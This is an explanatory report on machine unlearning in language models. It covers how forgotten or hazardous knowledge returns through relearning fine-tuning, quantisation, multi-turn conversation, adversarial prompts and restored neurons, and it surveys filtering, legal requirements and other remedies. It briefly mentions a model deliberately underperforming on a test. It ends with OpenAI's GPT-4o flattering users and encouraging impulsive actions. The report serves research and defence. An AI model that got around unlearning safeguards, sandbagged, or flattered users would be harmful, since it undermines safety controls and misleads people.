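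A developer can use the number of forget-set questions a model still answers correctly as a rough guide to whether unlearning succeeded, provided the model still works. Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, compared each of 234 unlearned models that handle both images and text with a reference trained only on the retain set. Among the 170 models that kept at least 70% accuracy on retained questions, fewer correct answers on the forget set generally meant a closer match to the reference's scores. In the other 64, unlearning had gone too far, and ranking methods by their forget-set scores gave the opposite order to ranking them by closeness to the reference.

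Even a match in scores may be superficial. Of those 170 models, 132 were closer to the reference's scores than the original model was, but 159 were further from the reference in their internal activations. Membership inference was not much help, because its results weren't reliably related to how close a model was to the reference's scores. Khan and colleagues also found a more basic fault in one popular question set, which had 4,377 rows but only 1,175 different questions. A random split put about half of the forget questions in the retain set too, so the model was supposed to both forget and retain them.

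Some tests give the model the information they are meant to detect. According to Khan and colleagues, Feng and colleagues showed in 2025 that evaluations can be inconclusive for this reason and because results depend on the task. One of RWKU's adversarial questions gives background about the person first. If an unlearned model answers 60% of questions correctly after such background, that score is hard to interpret without a comparison. If a reference model given the same background gets 55%, most of the unlearned model's correct answers probably came from the prompt or from guesswork. If the reference model gets 10%, the unlearned model has probably kept some of the information.

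The opposite mistake is to check only whether the model reproduces one reference answer. A model can pass such a test by paraphrasing the same information, as the one trained with NPO did for Hsiao Yun-Hwa. Cho and colleagues make this kind of criticism in the title of a 2025 paper, *Reference-specific unlearning metrics can hide the truth*.

### Asking more than once

Many tests use *greedy decoding*, in which the model always picks the most probable next word and so gives the same reply every time. Deployed assistants usually pick words at random in proportion to their probabilities, so a less likely answer can appear on another try. Maini and colleagues warn that greedy decoding can create an "illusion of forgetting", where the model starts to answer wrongly although the deleted answer is as probable as before.

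Suppose the assistant gives the former customer's address in 5% of its replies to a certain question, and otherwise says it doesn't know. A single greedy test would find nothing. The chance of seeing the address at least once in k independent tries is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^k

which is 64% for 20 tries and 95% for 60. It therefore takes about 60 replies without the address to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 5%, and only for that wording of the question.

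The same test again leads to different conclusions for the two aims. If the aim is that nobody ever sees the address, one appearance in a thousand replies is a failure. If the aim is data deletion, the company would also have to ask the retrained reference a thousand times. If the reference never gave the address, the appearance would be evidence that her conversations still influenced the unlearned model. It would not be evidence if the reference gave the address about as often, perhaps because other customers live on the same street.

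### Who gets the word "unlearning"?

Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for data deletion, mainly because of these problems with benchmarks. When a low score on forget-set questions counts as success, methods that block answers have an advantage, so researchers go on to develop better ways of blocking them. Yoon and colleagues want any paper that claims unlearning to name its reference model, explain where that model came from, and report how far the unlearned model is from it in both forgetting and usefulness.

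Yoon and colleagues accept the objection that nobody is going to retrain a frontier model to check a deletion, but answer that the difficulty of reaching a goal doesn't change it. As substitutes, they suggest repeating only the fine-tuning stage, running a smaller study, or using the last copy of the model saved before the data came in. A developer who has a fully retrained reference model could also release it instead of the unlearned model. References are therefore most useful for testing a method on a small scale, and applying the result to a larger model means assuming that the method works the same way there.

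A second objection comes from operators who only need the system not to output the material. Yoon and colleagues reply that suppressing output doesn't cover cases where the model learned a broader skill from the data, or where later processing might bring the material back. That is a fair answer to operators who claim to have deleted data, but it gives those who never made that claim a reason only to describe the result differently, not to change methods.

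Others doubt that a retrained model behaves as anyone wants. It may invent an answer because it lacks the facts, or answer correctly because another document contains them. Yoon and colleagues regard both as normal results of removing specified data, since deletion doesn't guarantee that a model will answer truthfully or decline to answer. If the former customer wants the assistant never to state her address, even if it learned it legitimately elsewhere, she is asking for a policy on what the assistant says as well as a deletion.

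They concede most to the objection that people could keep the familiar word and add a qualifier, as in "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning". They call this a reasonable compromise, as long as each label requires a particular kind of evidence. It is probably the most workable solution, because Triantafillou and colleagues want to use the unqualified word for the other problem, and neither group can make everyone else adopt its usage. A qualifier alone won't stop someone from claiming "data unlearning" based on a low ROUGE score.

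The table below lists the evidence needed for each aim. A test listed as unsuitable may still give a useful warning, but a good result on it doesn't show that the method has achieved the aim.

| Aim | Compare with | Suitable tests | Unsuitable as proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data deletion | A model retrained without the data, or a stated substitute | Forget quality; membership inference relative to the reference; new tasks that use skills learned from the data; usefulness relative to the reference | The lowest possible ROUGE score; refusals; RWKU or WMDP scores |
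| Suppression | A limit on disclosure, set in advance | Varied and adversarial questions; mixed questions; repeated sampling; questions on neighbouring subjects | Forget quality; one greedy reply; questions in a single format |
| Capability removal | A model that never had the capability | Relearning tests; new tasks in several formats | A low multiple-choice score; refusals; membership inference |
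| Change in conduct | A written rule with agreed limits, and the original model for side effects | New conversations, including some where the behaviour would be appropriate; tests of instruction following | TOFU or MUSE scores; lower probability for the bad replies used in training |

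## Does what a model has "forgotten" come back?

An unlearned model can pass the tests in the last section and still produce the forgotten material after a little more training, or later in the same conversation. Researchers have seen this with most of the common methods. It is hard to say what this proves, because a model can also produce material that somebody has just taught it.

### What a recovery proves

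Suppose researchers remove a set of facts from a model, then fine-tune it on the same facts, and its score rises from 25% to 90% (invented figures). Any working model would improve with that training, so to find out whether the facts had stayed in the parameters, they have to give the same training to a model that never learned the facts and compare the results.

| Further training steps | Unlearned model | Model that never learned the facts |
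|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 10 | 70% | 32% |
| 100 | 82% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 90% |

After ten steps the unlearned model is 38 points ahead, so something useful must have survived the unlearning. After 1,000 steps the two models are level, and anyone who looked only then would learn nothing. If a_U(k) and a_N(k) are the two scores after k steps, the number to report is

G(k) = a_U(k) − a_N(k)

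for several values of k, starting with small ones. Capability removal requires G to stay near zero throughout. Even then, the result covers only the kinds of training that the researchers tried.

Tests that rely on prompts also need a control, as the questions with added background in the last section showed. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) criticises both kinds of test because they often add information to the model. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about soft token attacks, a powerful method that had seemed to extract supposedly unlearned material. If an attack can make a model produce a text whether or not the model was trained on it, the attack's success is not evidence that the model remembers the text.

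A model retrained without the data is a good control when the data is about invented authors. Nobody has such a model for knowledge from pretraining, so researchers needed a test that works without one.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger found a way around the problem in 2024. They divide the facts to be forgotten into two groups that share as little information as possible, and unlearn both. Then they fine-tune the model on the first group and test it on the second. One of their datasets lists twentieth-century events and their dates. Fine-tuning a model on the dates of 800 events doesn't teach it when 200 unrelated events happened, so if it then gets those right, it must have kept their dates through the unlearning.

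With the unlearning methods of the time, this retraining brought back 88% of the accuracy the model had before unlearning. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, a post about the work, explains that the fine-tuning should make the model "try" to answer, while accuracy on the held-out facts should stay low if the information is gone. It should also be fairly hard for a model to pass the test by deliberately underperforming, since the held-out questions are of the same kind as those it was just trained on. Resistance to known jailbreaks is a weaker standard, because someone may find a new one.

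*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of test on Llama 3.1 8B, using WMDP's computer security questions, deduplicated and split 80/20. The original model answered 57.6% correctly. RMU lowered this to 28.7%, and retraining on the 80% raised it to 54.6% on the held-out 20%. Guessing scores 25%, so the model had regained about nine tenths of its original margin over chance.

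Practice with four-choice questions probably explains little of RMU's 26-point rise, because another method's score rose by only 5.7 points after the same retraining.

### When harmless training brings it back

Forgotten material can return without anyone attacking the model. Companies regularly fine-tune their assistants on new data, which can restore what an earlier round of unlearning suppressed. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that Deeb and Roger undid the unlearning of business questions by fine-tuning on other subjects, such as chemistry.

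The earlier BLUR benchmark paper concluded that a model recovers more forgotten material when the new training data is closer to it in topic. Yoon, Hong and colleagues found two faults in that comparison. The closer datasets were larger, so the model trained on them for more steps, and recovery rose and fell during training, so a single measurement could miss its peak. When they gave every dataset the same number of steps and recorded the highest score, most of the advantage of related topics disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, even "Lorem ipsum" filler text brought back about as much as passages describing Harry Potter. Since the filler contains no information about Harry Potter, this is fairly direct evidence that the model had retained the knowledge.

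They then tested whether the form of the sentences mattered more. They measured the similarity of two sentences by counting the single-character edits d needed to turn one into the other:

similarity = 1 − d / (length of the longer sentence)

Turning "cat" into "cart" takes one edit and the longer word has four letters, so the similarity is 0.75.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on TOFU, made it unlearn ten of the dataset's fictional authors, and then tried to bring back those authors' full names using two sets of training questions. The first set was about the same ten authors but asked for other details, such as their birthplaces. The second set asked for full names, as the test did, but for authors the model was supposed to remember. Average similarity to the test questions was 0.23 for the first set and 0.45 for the second.

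Training on the second set consistently brought back more names than training on the first. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, further training on the first set recovered nothing, even though its questions often contained the missing names. A few steps on the second set restored forgotten names, although it contained only other people's names. SCRUB, another unlearning method, suppressed the names sooner than gradient ascent or NPO did, but training on the second set restored them completely.

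The model may have partly learned to avoid a certain kind of sentence, and practice at writing such sentences removed the avoidance. The measurements partly support this, because training on similar sentences moved the parameters in much the same direction as training on the forgotten answers would have. Yoon, Hong and colleagues therefore suggest rewording the forget set in many different ways before unlearning. In their tests, this made recovery much harder, sped up the forgetting and did less harm to general ability.

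A company that fine-tunes its assistant every month on conversations laid out in the same way will find it hard to avoid training on data of similar form, so a test the model passed in March is weak evidence about the model in use in June.

### Rounding the parameters

Operators often store a model's parameters less precisely to save memory and computation, which is called *quantisation*. With four bits per parameter, each value has to be one of 16 levels. Rounding to these levels can undo unlearning because methods that protect general ability tend to change parameters only slightly, so the values before and after unlearning can round to the same level.

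Suppose quantisation rounds each parameter to the nearest multiple of 0.1, and unlearning moves a parameter from 0.42 to 0.44. Both values round to 0.4, so the quantised parameter is the same as it would be without unlearning. A shift of 0.02 changes the rounded value of only about one parameter in five. Those parameters move by a full 0.1, so some of the update survives in a coarser form, but it may no longer have the intended effect.

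Rounding adds no facts about the forgotten material, so if that material reappears in the quantised model, the parameters must still have held it. No separate control is needed to show this. Larger updates during unlearning would survive rounding better but would do more damage to other abilities. The simplest precaution is to test the version that users will receive.

### Later in the conversation

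In most benchmarks, each question starts a new conversation. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Pan and Wang (2026) continued the conversation after the first answer, as ordinary users do. They tested Llama 3 8B and Zephyr 7B, with WMDP's biology questions as the unlearning target.

In one test they told the model when its answer was wrong and had it choose among the other three options. In another they only asked it to reconsider, without saying whether its answer was right. The table gives results for Llama.

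| Model | First answers correct | Second choices correct after a wrong first answer | Answers correct after reconsidering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.9% | 48.9% | 65.5% |
| Gradient ascent | 25.0% | 67.5% | 41.5% |
| NPO | 24.9% | 60.3% | 47.8% |
| RMU | 26.9% | 36.8% | 26.8% |
| Guessing | 25.0% | 33.3% | 25.0% |

Ruling out one option gives the model some help, so second choices should be compared with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly. The gradient ascent and NPO models did far better than that. They also beat the original model, whose errors were mostly on questions it couldn't answer, because their errors included many questions the original could answer. Asking the NPO model to reconsider gave it no help, but nearly doubled its score. Chance is still an imperfect baseline, since a model with no special knowledge of biology might eliminate some implausible options.

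RMU looks much more robust, partly because the model rarely changed its answers. When told that an answer was wrong, the RMU model chose a different one in only 17.6% of cases, compared with 99.8% for the original. Stronger versions of gradient ascent and NPO also recovered less and became similarly rigid. A model that repeats its answer whatever the user says may not have lost any knowledge, and it would make a poor support assistant.

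Earlier turns in a conversation can partly restore forgotten knowledge even when they concern another subject. In Llama, dialogue before the test question had this effect regardless of the dialogue's subject or format. In Zephyr, it happened mainly after other multiple-choice questions, including ones on sociology, and the effect was stronger when the questions were on the target subject. Sociology questions can't teach a model biology, so the recovery suggests that the model had retained the knowledge. This result also fits the finding that similar sentence form matters more than topic during fine-tuning.

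### Microsoft's stress test

On 30 November 2026 Microsoft Research published *Forgotten, or just hidden?*, a post about Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues' *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), a study by Microsoft Research staff and researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on all 200 TOFU authors, then applied six unlearning methods to identical copies of the resulting model.

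NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO change the model itself. AltPO makes the old answers less likely and plausible alternatives more likely. The other two methods only add to the input. ICUL adds altered examples, and SPUL adds a short sequence of numbers trained to steer the model away from the forget set.

The researchers then tried eight sets of adversarial prompts on the four models with changed parameters, using all 40 questions about two deleted authors. They left out ICUL and SPUL, which had already failed the ordinary test on larger forget sets. A separate language model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the deleted answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a recovery.

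| Method | Forget quality, 2 authors removed | Forget quality, 20 authors removed | Recovery rate under adversarial prompts, 2 authors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.942 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.984 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.994 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.581 | 84.3% |
| ICUL | 0.405 | 0.006 | – |
| SPUL | 0.266 | 0.001 | – |

By these figures, unlearning with SimNPO lowered the recovery rate by only about 13 points, although the standard test could hardly distinguish the model from one never trained on the two authors. Some replies almost certainly came from memories that survived unlearning. For example, the NPO model reproduced almost word for word a long sentence about how an invented author's parents had influenced his style.

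The recovery rates are harder to trust. The study leaves out the most important comparison, the rate for a model that never learned about the two authors. Some answers are easy to guess. One of the paper's main examples is the recovered birthplace of an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, who was born in Kuwait City. Wrong answers could also count as recoveries. When asked about the same author's parents, the SimNPO model incorrectly described them as an architect and a journalist instead of a florist and a game developer, and the reply scored 0.739.

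Gupta and colleagues checked their scoring. Across 1,280 replies it correlated at 0.924 with ROUGE-L, though that measure also gives high scores to wrong answers that follow the right sentence pattern. One person judged ten replies without seeing the scores and agreed with the automatic decision on seven. Of the other three, two had been wrongly flagged as disclosures, and one was a real disclosure that scored 0.190, just under the threshold. Even the most straightforward of the eight prompt sets succeeded at least 77.5% of the time, so the forgetting was very shallow, the scoring was generous, or both.

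The scores for matching questions and prompts correlated only weakly between methods, from −0.02 to 0.29. This is further evidence against guesswork as the main explanation, because lucky guesses should have succeeded on the same easy questions with every method.

Plain translations of the questions into seven languages recovered far fewer answers, 33 in 1,116 replies or 2.95%. That test counted a reply as a leak if its ROUGE-L score exceeded 0.3, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. Word overlap may also miss correct answers in another script, and the three languages with no recorded leaks were Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. Failing to recover an answer with one way of asking doesn't show that the model has lost the knowledge.

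### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also look for surviving knowledge in the model's internal calculations. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, examined public models in which other developers had tried to unlearn computer security knowledge. They concluded that most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge.

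Infobae's news report *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento sobre* (2026) describes a study in which Shone and Dunlap tested 23 models on WMDP's 1,987 computer security questions. Most models' scores had fallen towards chance on the usual test. The researchers then compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the possible answers. In 14 models, the right answer still had the highest probability on most of the questions the original model had answered correctly.

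The methods with the best scores on the usual test worked rather like a backdoor. After unlearning, certain neurons (small units in the network) fired 20 to 100 times more strongly on computer security text and remained weak on other text. Their output disrupted the calculation of an answer without erasing the information it drew on. In some models, restoring a small group of altered neurons brought the lost answers back. Restoring randomly chosen neurons did almost nothing, which shows that the recovery didn't come simply from returning part of the network to its old state.

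Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and a method called TAR seemed to work differently. Models treated with these methods apparently still computed the answer in their middle layers, then suppressed it in layers near the end. The study found that 14 of the 23 models retained answers, but it didn't test whether any of the 23 could help someone carry out an attack.

Shone and Dunlap also suspect that a method that truly erased hazardous knowledge might score poorly on current benchmarks. The knowledge may be so connected to other subjects that removing it would also damage the model's knowledge of those subjects, which the benchmarks penalise.

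### Making the forgetting last

Ordinary unlearning raises the forget loss ℓ_F(θ) at the model's current parameters. Two kinds of method try to keep it high after somebody trains the model further. *Training against relearning*, the idea behind TAR, raises

ℓ_F(θ + a(θ))

where a(θ) is the change that a short, simulated relearning run would make. The developer repeatedly simulates an attack and adjusts the starting parameters so that the attack achieves less. If this works, an attacker needs more data or computation than before. It is expensive, because each update contains a small training run of its own, and the protection is only as broad as the simulated attacks. In practice, resistance to one kind of fine-tuning hasn't always carried over to another. The signs that TAR models still compute the suppressed answers also suggest that the method mostly makes existing knowledge harder to reach.

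The second approach looks for a *flatter loss surface*. It raises the lowest forget loss anywhere within a distance ρ of the current parameters:

min over ‖e‖ ≤ ρ of ℓ_F(θ + e)

If the forget loss is high throughout the neighbourhood of the model's weights, a few small training steps in any direction won't restore the material. The usual technique, *sharpness-aware minimisation*, needs roughly twice the computation per step because it first finds the worst nearby point, then uses the gradient there to update the weights. An attacker can defeat it by moving the weights further than ρ, the radius of the neighbourhood.

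Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation for why relearning is so fast, even after unlearning with a flatter surface. A model's activations vary a great deal along a few directions, which many texts share, and very little along the rest. Unlearning mostly changes activations along the high-variance directions, and relearning reverses those changes first. Under simplifying assumptions, the share of a change that relearning reverses after T steps is about

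1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where σ² is the variance along that direction and c is a positive constant. If cσ² is 1, three steps reverse 95% of the change. If the variance is a hundred times smaller, they reverse only 3%.

Their method, *Minor Component Unlearning* (MCU), therefore excludes the high-variance directions and concentrates the change in the others. The table shows the effect of adding MCU to *MLP Breaking*, which trains the outputs of certain layers to differ from their original values. CIR, an earlier technique, removes high-variance directions from each update. All scores are for WMDP's computer security questions.

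| Method | After unlearning | After retraining on the other 80% | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | – | 65.1% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| with MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% | 60.4% |
| with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

The combination is a large improvement, and the model loses almost no general knowledge. Most of the gain came from CIR, and MCU by itself made only a small difference. The test used only one type of attack, so the result doesn't show how well the model would resist a longer attack or one with different data.

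Lee and colleagues (a different group from the one behind MUSE) proposed a more thorough remedy in 2025. The developer first unlearns the material, then trains a fresh model to imitate the unlearned model's outputs and discards the unlearned model's parameters. If those outputs never reflect a fact, the fresh model has nothing to learn it from, so it could lack knowledge that the first model only suppressed.

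This *distillation* requires much more computation than ordinary unlearning, because the developer has to train a new model on a large body of text. The student may also be less capable than its teacher, and it can learn any knowledge that still shows in the teacher's outputs, such as paraphrases of the deleted answers. Distillation does not amount to data deletion either. If the support company used its old assistant as the teacher, the former customer's conversations could still influence the new assistant through the teacher's word probabilities.

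### Keeping the knowledge out or apart

Developers can remove hazardous text before pretraining. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used a classifier to find harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then pretrained models from scratch on the remaining text. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities, measured relative to random guessing, fell by 33%, and the models kept their useful abilities. For example, if the unfiltered model had scored 30 points above chance, the filtered one would have scored about 20 points above it, a worthwhile reduction that still leaves much of the ability.

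In EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tested how well filtering withstands tampering. They removed the kind of biological knowledge that WMDP tests from the training data, then tried to train it back in with up to 300 million tokens of text. They conclude that filtering is a tamper-resistant safeguard for open-weight models. This fits the logic of recovery tests, since a model that never learned the material has nothing to recover and an attacker has to teach it from scratch. Filtered models also provide a control, which most tests of hazardous knowledge lack.

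Filtering can't help a model already in use, because it has to happen before training. Changing the filter later means repeating the pretraining, and a filter that is too broad removes ordinary science along with the hazardous material. Filtering fails when the removed information reaches the model another way. The classifier may overlook some texts, the model may work out an answer from harmless facts, or a user may put the information in the prompt. An attacker with enough text and computation can still train the model on the subject.

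Another approach trains on the hazardous material but confines what the model learns from it to removable parameters. In July 2026, Anthropic described one such method as a way to isolate knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses in modules that can be switched on or off. A single pretraining run could then produce both the public and full versions of a model that Li and colleagues proposed, whereas filtering would require two runs.

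AE Studio (2026), which led the research with Anthropic, claims that one model trained with this method, GRAM, matched several separately trained models at every size tested. It also claims that a model without the module behaved as if it had never learned the material, even when simulated attackers tried to train it back in. Both claims come from a press release by an interested party. Anthropic is more cautious. It hasn't tested GRAM at the scale of the largest models or used it in any Claude model, and the experiments measured how well the models predicted text, not how well they did real tasks.

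The developer also has to adopt this design before training. The method would fail if the hazardous knowledge spread into the shared parameters, or if those parameters depended on it for something else. Anthropic warns that some knowledge may be too entangled for any method to separate cleanly, and this limits filtering as well.

### When suppression is enough

*SoK* suggests that privacy law may require real removal, while controlling harmful knowledge may require only suppression. Whether suppression is enough also depends on who holds the model's parameters.

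When a company runs a model on its own computers, users can send prompts, but they can't fine-tune the model, round its parameters or restore individual neurons. The company can combine suppression with filters, watch for attempts to get round them, and correct the model when one succeeds. Suppression can then be a reasonable safeguard, provided the company has tested it with adversarial prompts and long conversations. If the company lets customers fine-tune the model, it also needs to test for relearning. Its own updates can also bring suppressed material back, so it should repeat the tests after every round of fine-tuning or quantisation.

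Once a developer publishes the parameters, anyone can make all of these changes in private, and nobody can recall the copies. Xiao and colleagues warn that a small amount of fine-tuning may then be enough to reverse the unlearning. Suppressing hazardous knowledge in a published model does little more than delay its recovery. The developer would need filtering, removable modules or some other method that leaves the model behaving much like one that never learned the subject, even after a determined attempt to retrain it.

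The support company hosts its own assistant, so if the flattery returns after an update, the company can measure it and train the assistant again. Hosting makes no difference to the former customer's request for data deletion.

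## Which method fits which problem after deployment?

Unlike the users who complained about flattery, the former customer can cite a law. This affects the choice of method because a regulator or court may require a company to remove data even when a filter would hide it just as well.

### What privacy law demands

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand the erasure of their personal data on several grounds. The former customer could withdraw her consent, argue that the company no longer needs the conversations for their original purpose, or argue that it had no lawful basis for training on them. The company can refuse in some cases, for example if it needs the records for a legal claim. It normally has one month to respond, and can take two more if the request is complex.

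Article 17 plainly covers the conversations in the company's archive. Whether it also covers the model depends on whether the parameters contain personal data. At Ireland's request, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up of the EU's national privacy regulators, considered this question in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The board concluded that personal data can remain "absorbed" in the parameters even though nobody can read it there directly. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the risks of someone extracting the data from the model and of a query revealing it, even by accident, are both insignificant. Regulators have to judge this case by case, and a developer's assertion alone isn't enough.

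The test covers every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A filter on the support assistant reduces what customers can get from it, but the company still holds the parameters and can query the model without the filter. Relying on a filter alone to call the model anonymous would therefore be risky.

Her account of an illness strengthens her position. The GDPR prohibits the use of health data unless a specific exception applies. The EDPB cites a ruling by the EU's highest court that, without such an exception, the prohibition covers a whole dataset if it contains even one sensitive item and the items could not be separated when they were collected.

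If a regulator finds that a company unlawfully trained a model on personal data, it can impose a fine or order the company to erase part of the dataset. If partial erasure isn't possible, it can order the company to erase the whole dataset, the model or both, provided this is proportionate. The regulator can consider the risk to the people concerned, the volume of data, the feasibility of the measure and whether the company could retrain instead. Bogen and colleagues think it would probably be too broad a reading of Article 17 to require deleting an entire model because of one person's request.

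The EDPB's opinion mentions unlearning only as a possible extra safeguard. A company could, for instance, let people report memorised data and how to reproduce it, then test unlearning techniques on those cases. The opinion doesn't establish that such techniques satisfy Article 17. There is also little settled enforcement. According to Xu and colleagues, Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, but a court set aside the decision after OpenAI challenged it.

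Suppression has been enough in at least one setting. Bogen and colleagues describe a 2019 ruling in which the EU's highest court required Google to hide certain links from people searching within the EU, but not necessarily to delete the information from its storage. The ruling is a weak precedent for letting the support company leave its customer's conversations in the model, because Google was indexing other people's pages, while the company chose to train on those conversations.

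### Copyright claims about training, models and outputs

A copyright owner may object to copying a work for training, to a copy inside the model, or to the model's output. A filter addresses only the output.

In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case about the lyrics of nine songs, brought by GEMA, a German society that manages rights for songwriters and music publishers. Förster (2026) explains that GEMA's claims about training concerned only copies in the model, so the collection of training data was not in dispute. According to the editors' headnotes to the judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the court compared the original lyrics with the models' answers to simple prompts and inferred that the models had memorised them. It held that a memorised text is a copy under German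 law because it is physically fixed and a user can make it perceptible indirectly.

CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* explains that the Munich Regional Court found the copies of lyrics in both the model's parameters and its outputs unlawful. According to a law firm's case summary, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, OpenAI must stop reproducing the lyrics and stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany. A filter could stop the reproduction but not the storage. The court accepted that removing training data from a finished model is difficult, but held the provider responsible for preventing further infringement. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests combining filters with licences or with retraining for later versions. Of these, only a licence could make the existing copy lawful without changing the model.

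Suppressing lyrics could make it harder to prove that a model contains them, because a claimant loses the most convenient evidence once a simple prompt no longer produces them. This gives developers an incentive to suppress the lyrics, even though suppression doesn't remove the copy from the model.

OpenAI has appealed, and the case is before the Munich Higher Regional Court. According to Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026), the company argues that its models learn statistical relationships and don't store copies that anyone can simply retrieve. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the ruling covers only the nine lyrics, and that a Hungarian case before the EU's highest court, C-250/25, may settle some of the same questions.

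The same Munich chamber went further in July 2026, when it ruled for GEMA against Suno, a music generator, over six songs. DATEV reports that the court upheld claims about copying for training in the United States, copies in the model in Germany, and outputs. The order in LG München I (2026) forbids Suno from copying the songs in the United States to train a music-generating model without GEMA's consent, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. To comply, Suno would have to leave the songs out of its next training run or obtain a licence. The judgment was not yet final when Groove's *Musik-KI-Anbieter Suno vor Gericht* (2026) reported it.

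London's High Court reached a different conclusion about the model in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, also in November 2025. Getty, a picture agency, dropped its claim about training during the trial because it lacked evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its claim about outputs, after Stability blocked the prompts that produced them. Its remaining copyright claim was that Stable Diffusion, Stability's image generator, was an "infringing copy" that the company had brought into the country. The judge rejected this because the model's parameters did not store or reproduce Getty's pictures. She found only limited trade mark infringement, over watermarks in some images from early versions. In December 2025 she allowed Getty to appeal on the copyright point.

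The two courts applied different laws to different evidence. Simple prompts made the model reproduce long passages of the German lyrics, whereas the English judge found no stored pictures. So a developer can't assume that a model does or doesn't contain copies.

In the United States, the best response to a copyright claim may depend on *fair use*, a defence that permits some copying for a different purpose. Bogen and colleagues report that, in the most comparable cases, courts have accepted intermediate copies made to produce something new. They expect courts to be less lenient about an output that closely resembles the original, unless it is a parody or comments on the work. A developer facing only claims about such outputs may do better with output controls than deletion, which would also prevent lawful uses of the work.

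### What safety demands

When the concern is that a model could help someone build a weapon, the aim is to reduce harm rather than to enforce an individual's right to erasure. Bogen and colleagues conclude that unlearning can make some dangerous outputs less likely but can't make a system safe by itself. Their example is a model that suggests formulas for new drugs. Establishing that a molecule is safe to swallow takes laboratory work and human trials, so safety depends on more than the model.

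They recommend using unlearning alongside other measures, such as content filters and rules on acceptable use. They also argue that people often care mainly about what the system produces, so it may be more useful to research suppression than removal. One exception is illegal training material, such as images of child sexual abuse, which may need to be removed.

Bogen and colleagues compare the hope for a model that can do "everything but X" to the old hope for a personal computer that runs every program except the harmful ones. Nobody has found a simple way to build such a computer, because the flexibility that lets it run useful programs also lets it run harmful ones. This is a good reason to distrust promises of perfect control, but partial control can still be useful.

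### Six things a developer can do to a live model

The options below differ most in speed and in what the developer can honestly claim afterwards. The times are rough estimates for a company that hosts its own model and has tests ready.

| Option | Time to take effect | Cost | Main side effects | What it can claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier version | Hours to a day | Very low, if a copy exists | Loses every improvement made since | Data deletion, if that version predates the data; otherwise only the earlier version's conduct |
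| Change the standing instructions | Minutes to hours | Very low | Can change replies on other subjects | Suppression |
| Add a filter | Hours to days | Low, plus a check on each message | Blocks some harmless replies | Suppression |
| Fine-tune on better replies | Days to weeks | Moderate, much of it for testing | Can weaken other skills or instruction following | A measured change in conduct, usually by suppression |
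| Edit a fact | Hours to days | Low | Can disturb related facts | Suppression of the old answer |
| Omit the data from the next training run | Days for a small fine-tuning stage, months for pretraining | Low to prohibitive | Loses skills learned from the data | Data deletion for the stages repeated |

Returning to an earlier version is the only option that can be both quick and exact. If the company saved a model before the former customer's conversations entered the training data, that model never learned from them. But it lacks everything the company added later, including any safety fixes.

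When leaks are rare, even an accurate filter can block many more harmless replies than leaks. Suppose the company sends a million replies a month, 100 of which reveal private information. A filter that catches 99% of these and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the others would stop 99 leaks and about 5,000 harmless replies. Only about 2% of the blocked replies would contain private information. A narrower filter for one address would wrongly block far fewer replies, but it would miss a description such as "the yellow house opposite the school".

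Changing the instructions takes the least effort, but Bogen and colleagues consider it generally imprecise, and it may or may not work. An operator can still use it as a stopgap while preparing something more reliable.

Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, in *Forget Me Not?* (2026), recommend that companies use exact or certified deletion for legally significant requests, which gives them a record to show an auditor, and filters and prompts for everyday safety. They also argue that the remedy should be proportionate to the harm, with targeted unlearning for lesser violations and deletion of the whole model for serious ones. The advice is sensible, but certified deletion isn't available for most language models, so in practice meeting legally significant requests usually means retraining.

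### How OpenAI withdrew a flattering model

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it flattered them excessively. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

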